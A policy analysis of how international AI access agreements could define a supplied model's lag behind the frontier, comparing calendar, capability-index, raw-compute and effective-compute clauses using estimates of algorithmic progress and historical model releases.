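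**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Epoch AI asks whether the compute behind a small model should then include the training of the large model that generated its data. A narrower rule would count only the operations used to generate the data, as the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act do. A developer could avoid counting those operations by getting the data from a partner company. Under a maximum lag, it would instead have an incentive to generate far more data than the model needs and count all of it.

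Whether discarded runs and other experiments count toward a model's training compute could reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller, but Epoch AI thinks its total development compute, including experiments, was likely larger, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. But one experiment can inform several models, and the developer would decide how to divide its compute among them. Leaving experiments out is simpler, but the drafters then have to specify when a failed run counts as an experiment and when it counts as the first part of a successful run.

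Counting compute by company avoids having to divide it among models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes applying frontier regulation to developers whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold, instead of to individual models. Outsiders can estimate company totals more easily. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute use of five leading developers. Such totals could help the parties agree on whose models belong at the frontier, but they don't measure the distance between two models from the same company.

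In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If only the student's training compute counts, a supplier bound by a minimum lag can distil the reference model into a student that uses a tenth of the compute but keeps many of its abilities, and then export the student. If the teacher's training compute counts too, any model distilled from the reference model has a higher total than the reference model, so a minimum lag would block even a very weak student and a maximum lag would accept one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

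Fine-tuning raises a similar issue, because the new model starts from an older model's weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the EU, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. But according to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. The clause would have to specify whether the supervising models' compute counts toward Astra's total.

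A workable rule would count every operation that changed the model's weights or produced its training data, whoever performed it, but exclude experiments. The developer would declare any teacher model separately. The agreement could then ban the supplier from distilling the reference model for export, or set a separate limit for distilled models.

Under any rule, a supplier bound by a maximum lag can pad a weak model's training compute total by training it longer than is useful. The extra training is expensive, but it may be unnecessary if one of the supplier's developers already has a large, disappointing model to hand over.

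### Compute at the time of use

Training compute doesn't include the compute used to answer requests, which can also raise a model's performance. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a user can run many copies and keep the best result. Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 at low and maximum effort, with the same weights and therefore the same training compute.

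A minimum lag in training compute therefore restricts the recipient less than it appears to. A recipient with plenty of computing capacity can recover part of the gap by running an older model for longer, especially on tasks such as coding, where it can check answers automatically. The supplier can't prevent this if the recipient holds the weights. Under a maximum lag, the recipient bears the risk, because the supplier can provide a model with the required training compute but limit the tokens it may use. Such a clause needs the same guarantee of settings and usage limits as one that measures the lag in months.

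Counting the compute spent on using a model as well would not solve this, because the total would grow for as long as anyone used the model, and a popular old model would overtake a new one. A limit on compute per request makes more sense, but it regulates the service rather than the model.

### Measuring pretraining by its result

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different common yardstick for the pace of development. It proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

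A drafter could define the lag as a difference in log-perplexity. Padding a training run with wasted operations would not affect this measure, because they don't improve prediction. But the measure leaves out reasoning, as OpenAI acknowledges. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and similar values for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. A recipient with GPT-4 would be unlikely to accept that it had almost no lag behind GPT-5.2.

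Scores are also comparable only between developers that use the same test data and divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft could report a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because OpenAI shared its data. No model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so a fixed gap in perplexity would allow the recipient to fall further behind in ability.

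### Computers, chip plants and model weights

Governments have used technical thresholds to restrict access to technology before. In the 1990s, the US Commerce Department controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Its 1996 rules required a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China or Russia. Ordinary commercial machines kept catching up with the limit, so the government kept raising it, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times as high.

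In 2006 the department replaced the unit with the weighted teraflop, which counted vector processors, a type common in scientific supercomputers, three times as heavily as others. A lag clause written as a ratio to the reference model would not have needed the repeated increases. It could still need a new formula if developers change how they build models, as they did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the parties should agree in advance on who may revise the counting rules.

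Taiwan's rule for overseas chip plants is closer to a lag clause, because it sets a minimum lag that moves with the frontier. Under the "N-2" rule that Taiwanese officials described in late 2025, the chipmaker TSMC may only use manufacturing processes abroad that are at least two generations behind its most advanced process in Taiwan. TSMC began volume production of "2-nanometre" chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025, while its plant in Arizona was making "4-nanometre" chips.

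The nanometre figures are product names and no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. The 4-nanometre process is a refinement of the 5-nanometre one, so the generations run 5, 3, 2, and Arizona is two behind. TSMC's next process, A16, could count as a new generation or as a variant of the 2-nanometre one. If it is new, TSMC can export the 3-nanometre process once A16 production starts in Taiwan, but if it is a variant, TSMC has to wait. Defining a generation as a fixed tenfold step in training compute avoids this dispute.

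The United States nearly restricted exports of AI models based on their training compute. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It did not control open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The largest open-weight model with a reliable compute estimate at that time, Llama 3.1 405B, had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold.

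The exemption is worth copying, because a minimum lag that withholds a model weaker than one anyone can download costs the supplier sales and protects nothing. It is unknown how well the rest of the rule would have worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

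A fixed threshold like 10²⁶ covers more models every year. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it. If the trend at that time continued, about 30 models would be above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some researchers therefore propose thresholds relative to the largest training run to date, for example one-tenth of it. The number of models above a relative threshold should stay much steadier, because the threshold rises as the largest run grows. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, the threshold would rise by one compute generation about every 17 months.

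A lag clause in compute generations is this kind of threshold if the reference model is whichever one took the most compute. One unusual run can then move the threshold for everyone. In the table of older models, Grok 3 is the reference model, so a one-generation minimum lag sets the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the supplier may provide Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 becomes the reference model, the threshold drops to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the supplier may not even provide GPT-4. A developer that wants to export would therefore benefit from a rival's enormous run, even if the resulting model failed, or from an exaggerated claim about such a run.

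Using a group of models makes the line more stable. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) defines frontier models as those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. Such a ranking needs complete data only on the leading models, whereas a definition based on distance from the overall trend also shifts with the data on ordinary models. The parties could use the third-largest run, or the median of the top five, as the reference. They would still need declarations from developers outside the supplier's jurisdiction, or a rule that counts only the supplier's own developers.

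Even a well-chosen compute threshold identifies large models, not necessarily capable or dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards compute thresholds as at best an initial filter in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), since they can miss small models with harmful capabilities and flag large, harmless ones. The parties to an access agreement could use a threshold to decide which models the supplier must submit for testing before export. The supplier should also submit any model distilled from a frontier model, however little compute its own training took.

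## Effective compute, adjusted for algorithmic progress

Raw training compute ranks GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 because it ignores improvements in training methods. Effective compute accounts for these improvements by multiplying a model's raw compute by an efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods available on an agreed base date.

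effective compute = raw training compute in FLOP × efficiency multiplier since the base date

If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer's methods are six times as efficient as those of the base date, its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶. The lag can then use tenfold steps, as before:

effective generations behind = log₁₀(reference model's effective compute ÷ supplied model's effective compute)

A clause setting a maximum lag of one effective generation might read: "The supplier shall give the recipient access to a model with at least one-tenth of the reference model's effective compute."

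Models improve both because developers use more compute and because they use it better. The best argument for effective compute as a unit is that it tracks both. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A raw compute clause would treat the two as equal. Epoch AI infers from such results that methods became two to five times as efficient each year. Over five years, that puts gpt-oss-20b between 1.5 and 3.5 effective generations ahead of GPT-3.

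Effective compute has no maximum, and a developer can estimate it before releasing a model. But the clause must say what the multiplier covers. Fogelson and colleagues include cheaper hardware in effective compute because they start from spending. A clause that starts from FLOP already counts the extra operations that cheaper chips make possible, so its multiplier should cover only algorithms and data.

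### Estimating the multiplier

Ho and colleagues estimate the multiplier from the capability scores that they derived from overlapping benchmarks. They relate a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same C.

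To find k, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods. Only three families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. With k fixed, Ho and colleagues calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable ones. One year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

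The three families give very different answers:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range runs from 1, which would mean methods had not improved at all, to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose from 6 to 9.

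### What the competing estimates measure

The best-known earlier figure is a factor of about 3 a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It covers only the pretraining of language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI gives its 95% range as 1.5 to 64. The estimate assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. The Epoch AI piece, whose writer worked on that paper, calls this assumption clearly false and reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

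*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each level of capability, he measured how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach it fell over time. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher also considered other evidence, and his best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

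The method is sensitive to unusual models. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Training had not become ten times as efficient in that week, but the data for that level imply a 30,000-fold improvement a year, or more than 3,000-fold without Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16.

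Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. Followers can train on the leading model's outputs, copy published methods, and already know that the capability is achievable. These advantages help much less with progress at the frontier, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given level of compute.

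The distance between a reference model and a supplied model depends on frontier progress. A supplier can use catch-up progress to estimate how long a minimum lag will protect it. At Scher's best guess of 20-fold progress a year, a capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, which many more developers could afford. A supplier should know this before it gives up sales by withholding a model.

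Experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year when methods and datasets improved together. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and did not test post-training, synthetic data or improvements that matter mainly in large models, so they would expect a figure below 3.

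Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all show improvement by a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, and argues that the match is a coincidence. Two concern training efficiency, and the third concerns the cost of running a model.

The Epoch AI piece reviews the literature and gives a guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

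### One generation in months

The choice of multiplier changes how much time a generation represents. If raw compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a tenfold step takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(5), or about 17 months. Multiplying the fivefold growth by each estimate gives:

| Yearly multiplier | Source | Yearly growth in effective compute | Length of one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No adjustment | 5-fold | 17 months |
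| 1.57 | Patel and Han | 8-fold | 13 months |
| 3 | The 2024 estimate | 15-fold | 10 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 30-fold | 8 months |
| 16 | Scher, median | 80-fold | 6 months |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 300-fold | 5 months |

Under the same treaty wording, "one generation", the recipient could be 5 months behind or 17. The highest figure measures catch-up progress, so it is the wrong one to use here, but the term "effective compute" doesn't exclude it.

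A supplier will usually argue for a low multiplier, which makes an old model look closer to the frontier under a maximum lag and makes the recipient wait longer under a minimum lag. The recipient will argue for a high multiplier in both cases, and a developer that wants to export will do the same under a minimum lag.

The parties could end the argument by agreeing on one yearly multiplier, m, for all models. The clause then becomes:

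effective generations behind = log₁₀(raw compute ratio) + years between the models × log₁₀(m)

This measure adds a calendar lag to a raw compute lag, and the parties can calculate it as soon as they have the models' dates and FLOP counts. Suppose the supplied model is a year older than the reference model and used a third of the compute. With an annual multiplier of 3 for algorithmic progress, it is 0.95 generations behind, which is within a maximum lag of one generation. With a multiplier of 6, it is 1.26 generations behind and exceeds the limit. Under a cautious agreement, a model would comply only if it passed at both ends of an agreed range of multipliers, such as 3 to 10.

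An average multiplier also doesn't capture sudden improvements by one developer. GPT-5 came out roughly half a year after GPT-4.5, so at a multiplier of 6 a year, each unit of its compute counts about 2.4 times as much. GPT-5 would still rank below GPT-4.5 if it had used less than about 40% of GPT-4.5's raw compute. To be sure of ranking them correctly, the parties would need a separate multiplier for each model.

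### Gains that depend on scale

A single multiplier is accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with LSTMs, the older type they replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

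Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer optimisers, saved a small proportion of compute that was about the same at every scale. But the switch to Transformers and a better split of compute between model size and training data both appeared to save proportionally more in larger runs. They estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a log scale. The total gain was about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

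According to Epoch AI, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation of at least four orders of magnitude. They also did not test new datasets or post-training. Still, their comparison is direct evidence against a constant multiplier, which Ho and colleagues assumed because they had too little data to test it.

If the multiplier depends on scale, a supplier can exploit this under a maximum lag. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed 30-fold in a frontier run but only 8-fold in a small one. A supplier could use the method in a small model, claim the frontier multiplier, and overstate that model's effective compute almost fourfold, or by more than half a generation.

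The base date also becomes a problem. It cancels when one model's effective compute is divided by the other's if the multipliers are constant, but not if the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

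If raw compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as in their analysis, two such models trained a year apart are 0.8 effective generations apart with LSTMs as the base and 0.6 with ordinary Transformers. A supplier bound to a maximum lag would choose the Transformer base. The agreement therefore has to name a specific base method, preferably a recent one, instead of just a year.

### Secret methods

An auditor can count FLOP from a developer's logs without knowing much about how the developer trains its models, but checking a model's multiplier requires the full training recipe, including the data. The recipe is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the supplier will be especially reluctant to show it to a recipient that has agreed not to build frontier models.

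Under a maximum lag, a supplier can hide progress at the frontier. If the reference model uses a secret method that cuts the compute needed fivefold, and the supplied model used the same raw compute without that method, the real gap is 0.7 generations, but a declaration of FLOP alone would show no gap. Under a minimum lag, a developer that wants to export would keep quiet about the efficient methods in the supplied model to make it look further behind than it is. In the first case, the recipient could do little except test the models. In the second, the supplier's government would need to inspect its own developers.

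An independent auditor could see the recipe in confidence and test it by training small models with the developer's methods and with those of the base date, then comparing how much compute each set of methods needs to reach the same score. Small runs would miss gains that appear only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that developing and validating the largest past advances took large amounts of compute. An audit cheap enough to repeat for every model would probably miss the methods that matter most.

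The auditor also has to test the whole recipe at once, because the gains from separate improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total saving was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7-fold. Patel and Han's figures show a similar gap. Their 12-fold gain from better data and 3.7-fold gain from better model designs multiply to 44-fold, but their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. A supplier that multiplies the gains from its individual improvements can overstate its model's effective compute almost threefold.

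### Post-training, tools and distillation

Post-training is harder to include because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's review cites estimates that individual post-training techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that the gain for the first reasoning models was about tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for these gains. A tenfold gain is a whole generation, so a clause that leaves out post-training could be wrong by as much as the lag it is supposed to limit.

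Gains from reasoning also depend on how much compute the recipient can use to run the model. Scher's analysis uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so recent models seem to need little training compute partly because they use a lot of compute when they run. A supplied model's capability should therefore be measured only with settings and tools that the recipient can use.

Better tools can also raise a model's performance after its release without further training. If new software for running agents improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a recipient using that software could bring a model supplied under a minimum lag of one generation up to the reference model's level. The parties could fix the multiplier on the date of supply, which would give them legal certainty but would not restore the gap.

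Distillation can greatly multiply effective compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, a saving of more than 30-fold. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability, so it does not advance the frontier the way a better algorithm can. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models because the additional compute behind distillation could distort the relationship they wanted to measure between capability and the compute of the final training run. Scher includes them because followers do use distillation to catch up.

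A clause that sets a minimum lag should include the gain from distillation in the supplied model's effective compute. A distilled copy of the reference model then has high effective compute despite its small training run, so the supplier cannot export it as an old-generation model. If the multiplier omits distillation, the supplier can do so, just as it could under a raw compute measure.

### A capability index in disguise

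Giving each model its own multiplier would fix the ranking of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but if the multiplier comes from benchmark scores, the FLOP count no longer matters. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a model whose methods have quality b has a multiplier of exp((b − b₀)/k), where b₀ is the quality at the base date. Multiplying by its raw compute gives:

effective compute = F × exp((b − b₀)/k) = exp((C − b₀)/k)

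F no longer appears on the right-hand side. If a developer reports twice as much raw compute, its methods look half as efficient and its multiplier halves, so its effective compute stays the same. The ratio of two models' effective compute depends only on their capability scores and k. The parties could therefore get the same number from the index without auditing chips and electricity bills.

Measuring the lag in effective compute would also add an uncertain conversion to capability scores. With k at 0.168, one effective generation is 0.39 capability units, or about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if the two scales are aligned at GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the reference model were GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35), a maximum lag of one generation would require a score of about 150.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (152.58) would pass, and GPT-5 (150.00) would narrowly fail. Both would pass if k were taken from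 Llama 2, and both would fail if it were taken from Llama 3.1.

Effective compute also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks used to estimate it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions meant to raise its scores. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Part of the measured gain in efficiency therefore comes from choosing data that suits the tests. Epoch AI thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models generalise beyond the tests to some extent. But a developer subject to a maximum lag could tailor its data to the tests much more heavily, and the higher scores would look like the product of better methods.

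The choice of benchmark can even make progress look like decline. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the 2019 dataset of web pages. They think this is because their tests are mostly general questions in English. A recipient that wants a model for legal work might value the Pile far more than its multiplier suggests.

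Revisions to a capability index also cause problems, because a multiplier estimated from one version cannot be carried over to another. In 2025, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level with about a twentieth of its compute. He defined that level as 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, just below the model's score of 65.9. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model, scored 65 on the revised index, so current scores cannot show whether the prediction came true.

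### The trigger in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic has already used effective compute to help decide when to test a model again. The October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, included a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing. The policy called for a new comprehensive assessment if effective compute had risen more than fourfold since the last one, or if six months had passed.

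The first version, from 2023, also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the models that Anthropic tested and those that might be dangerous. In a review of its first year under the policy, included in its public history of the document, Anthropic (2026) admitted two failures, only the first of which it could measure exactly. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, it had also not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict with confidence how large the buffer was.

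Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 around regular public reports on risk. In the July 2026 version, the thresholds for stronger safeguards describe what models can do, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Effective compute appears in a footnote that explains what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, and fitting two years' progress into one year would make it 81-fold. A generation would then last about six months instead of thirteen. The threefold figures are only an example. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's own estimate of post-training progress, also threefold a year, was informal and came with no reasoning.

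A rough measure is good enough for a testing trigger, because a mistake usually leads only to an unnecessary test or a late one. The same error in a lag clause could put a state in breach of a treaty, or give away a model that the supplier meant to withhold. An access agreement could therefore use effective compute as a trigger, as Anthropic did. A fourfold rise at the frontier would oblige the parties to measure the lag again in some other unit. If they set the yearly multiplier too high, they would test more often than necessary.

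## What each clause delivers when progress speeds up, slows or stops

An access agreement could last ten years, and AI is unlikely to improve at a constant pace over that time. Two clauses that define the lag in different units can give the recipient the same model on the day of signing and very different models two years later. Setting the clauses to be equivalent at today's pace and then changing the pace shows how much the models they deliver would differ.

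### Four clauses that agree today

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), raw training compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows 5 × 6 = 30-fold a year. In six months, the frontier moves by:

- 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 index points
- √30 ≈ 5.5 times the effective compute
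- √5 ≈ 2.2 times the raw compute

A lag of any of these sizes therefore describes the same model as a six-month lag. The match is approximate because the yearly rates are rounded and come from separate estimates. The comparison also assumes, as Ho and colleagues do, that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Under that assumption, if progress doubles in speed, capability rises by 30 points a year and effective compute grows 900-fold (30 × 30) a year.

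In the table, the supplied model is always the oldest former frontier model that a maximum lag allows, or the newest that a minimum lag allows. Each cell gives that model's calendar lag and its gap in points once the new pace has settled in.

| Clause | Today's pace | Double speed | Half speed | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 months, 7.5 points | 6 months, 15 points | 6 months, 3.8 points | Gap closes after six months |
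| 7.5 index points | 6 months, 7.5 points | 3 months, 7.5 points | 12 months, 7.5 points | 7.5 points for good |
| 5.5 times effective compute | 6 months, 7.5 points | 3 months, 7.5 points | 12 months, 7.5 points | 7.5 points for good |
| 2.2 times raw compute, if algorithms change pace | 6 months, 7.5 points | 6 months, 15 points | 6 months, 3.8 points | 7.5 points for good |
| 2.2 times raw compute, if compute changes pace | 6 months, 7.5 points | 2 months, 5 points | Lag keeps growing | 7.5 points for good |

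If progress doubles in speed, the frontier gains 15 points in six months, so the calendar clause leaves the recipient twice as far behind in capability. The index clause keeps the gap at 7.5 points, which the frontier now covers in three months at 30 points a year. The effective compute clause also gives a three-month lag, because 900-fold yearly growth is about 5.5-fold growth per quarter.

Under a raw compute clause, the result depends on what sped progress up. If it was algorithms, they improve 180-fold a year (900 ÷ 5) while raw compute still grows fivefold, so a factor of 2.2 still takes six months and the gap doubles to 15 points. If it was compute, raw compute grows 150-fold a year (900 ÷ 6), and a factor of 2.2 takes only about two months (12 × log(2.24) ÷ log(150)). Probably no one could build chips and power plants fast enough for that. A raw compute clause will therefore probably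 behave like a calendar clause when progress speeds up.

**At half speed**, effective compute grows 5.5-fold a year. The calendar clause leaves a gap of only 3.8 points, while the lag under the index and effective compute clauses lengthens to a year. If the slowdown comes from algorithms, they have almost stopped improving, because raw compute alone grows fivefold a year. The lag under the raw compute clause then stays at six months.

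If a compute shortage causes the slowdown, the raw compute clause no longer holds the capability gap steady. If a lack of chips or electricity stops the largest training runs from growing while algorithms still improve sixfold a year, progress falls to 53% of its old pace, or 7.9 points a year. Every new frontier model then uses the same raw compute as the last, so the newest model that is 2.2 times behind in raw compute dates from six months before the shortage began. A year into the shortage, that model is 18 months and about 15 points behind. After two years it is 30 months and 23 points behind, and it still satisfies a maximum lag. Under a minimum lag, the supplier could offer something better only by training a smaller model with the new methods.

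If nobody trains a better model, every existing model will be at least six months old after six months. A maximum calendar lag of six months then requires the supplier to give the recipient the frontier model, and a minimum lag of six months allows the recipient to have it. By contrast, a minimum capability gap of 7.5 points bars the recipient from the best model for as long as the standstill lasts, even after the supplier has had years to study it. A maximum capability gap lets the supplier withhold that model for just as long.

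The gap and the lag take time to reach these figures after the pace changes. If the pace doubles tomorrow, the gap under the calendar clause will reach 15 points after six months, and the lag under the index clause will fall to three months after three months. If the pace halves, the lag under the index clause will take a year to reach twelve months.

Progress could also slow gradually. Fogelson and colleagues consider compute that grows as a power of time, for example with the square of the years elapsed, instead of exponentially. They prove that any gap between two developers that closes under exponential growth also closes under this slower growth. With such a slowdown, a lag set at six months would amount to a smaller capability gap every year, and a lag set at 7.5 points would mean an ever longer wait.

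### Two recent changes of pace

Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Negotiators in early 2024 could reasonably have treated a six-month lag and a 4-point lag as equivalent. Within a year or so, the six-month lag would have grown to 7.5 points, and the 4-point lag would have shrunk to about three months.

A second acceleration may be under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. METR investigated the effect for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute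 was not the reason. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain.

If the whole frontier sped up 1.9-fold, which is close to the case in which algorithms double the pace, a six-month lag would equal about 14 points and a 7.5-point lag would equal just over three months. A raw compute clause would not reflect the change, because compute would still be growing at the same rate.

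Rodriguez notes three limits to this evidence in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: the finding covers tasks that are easy to measure, METR's wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. If the speed-up can fall anywhere in that range, six months could correspond to anywhere from 10 to 22 points.

Public releases do not clearly show the acceleration. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise the old pace. The acceleration appears when Anthropic's internal models are included. Three of these finished training between July and October, and none was public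 when METR reported.

If the reference model is the best public release, the calendar and index clauses can both appear as generous as before while the developer's internal lead grows.

### The six-month clause on past releases

The next table also uses Epoch AI's September data to test a calendar clause on real models. For each date, it compares the best released model from any developer with the best model that was at least six months old. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 after compiling the September data, so the last two rows combine two editions of the index.

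| Date | Frontier model | Best model at least six months old | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) | GPT-4 (126.2) | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (142.7) | GPT-4o (128.8) | 13.9 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | o1 (142.7) | 7.3 |
| 16 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | o3 (147.1) | 3.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 11.4 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (167) | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | 10.8 |
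| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (167) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 8.5 |

If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a six-month lag should leave the recipient 7 points behind. The gap was almost exactly that on 7 August 2025, but on other dates under the same clause it ranged from zero to 13.9 points. It jumps whenever a developer releases a better model and drops whenever an older one turns six months old, and the recipient can influence neither event. In September 2026, the gap shrank by more than 2 points in two days because GPT-5.4 Pro became eligible.

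The first row covers the period in the record when progress came closest to stopping. No model beat GPT-4 on this index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. From mid-September 2023 until Claude 3 Opus arrived at the end of February 2024, a six-month clause would have given the recipient the world's top-scoring model. A clause allowing a maximum gap of 7.5 points would have let the supplier provide Claude 2 instead, which scores 119.5.

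In December 2024 the advantage reversed. OpenAI's o1 had raised the top score sharply, and the six-month clause would have given the recipient GPT-4o. A maximum gap of 7.5 points would have required a model scoring at least 135.2, which only models from the previous three months or so had reached.

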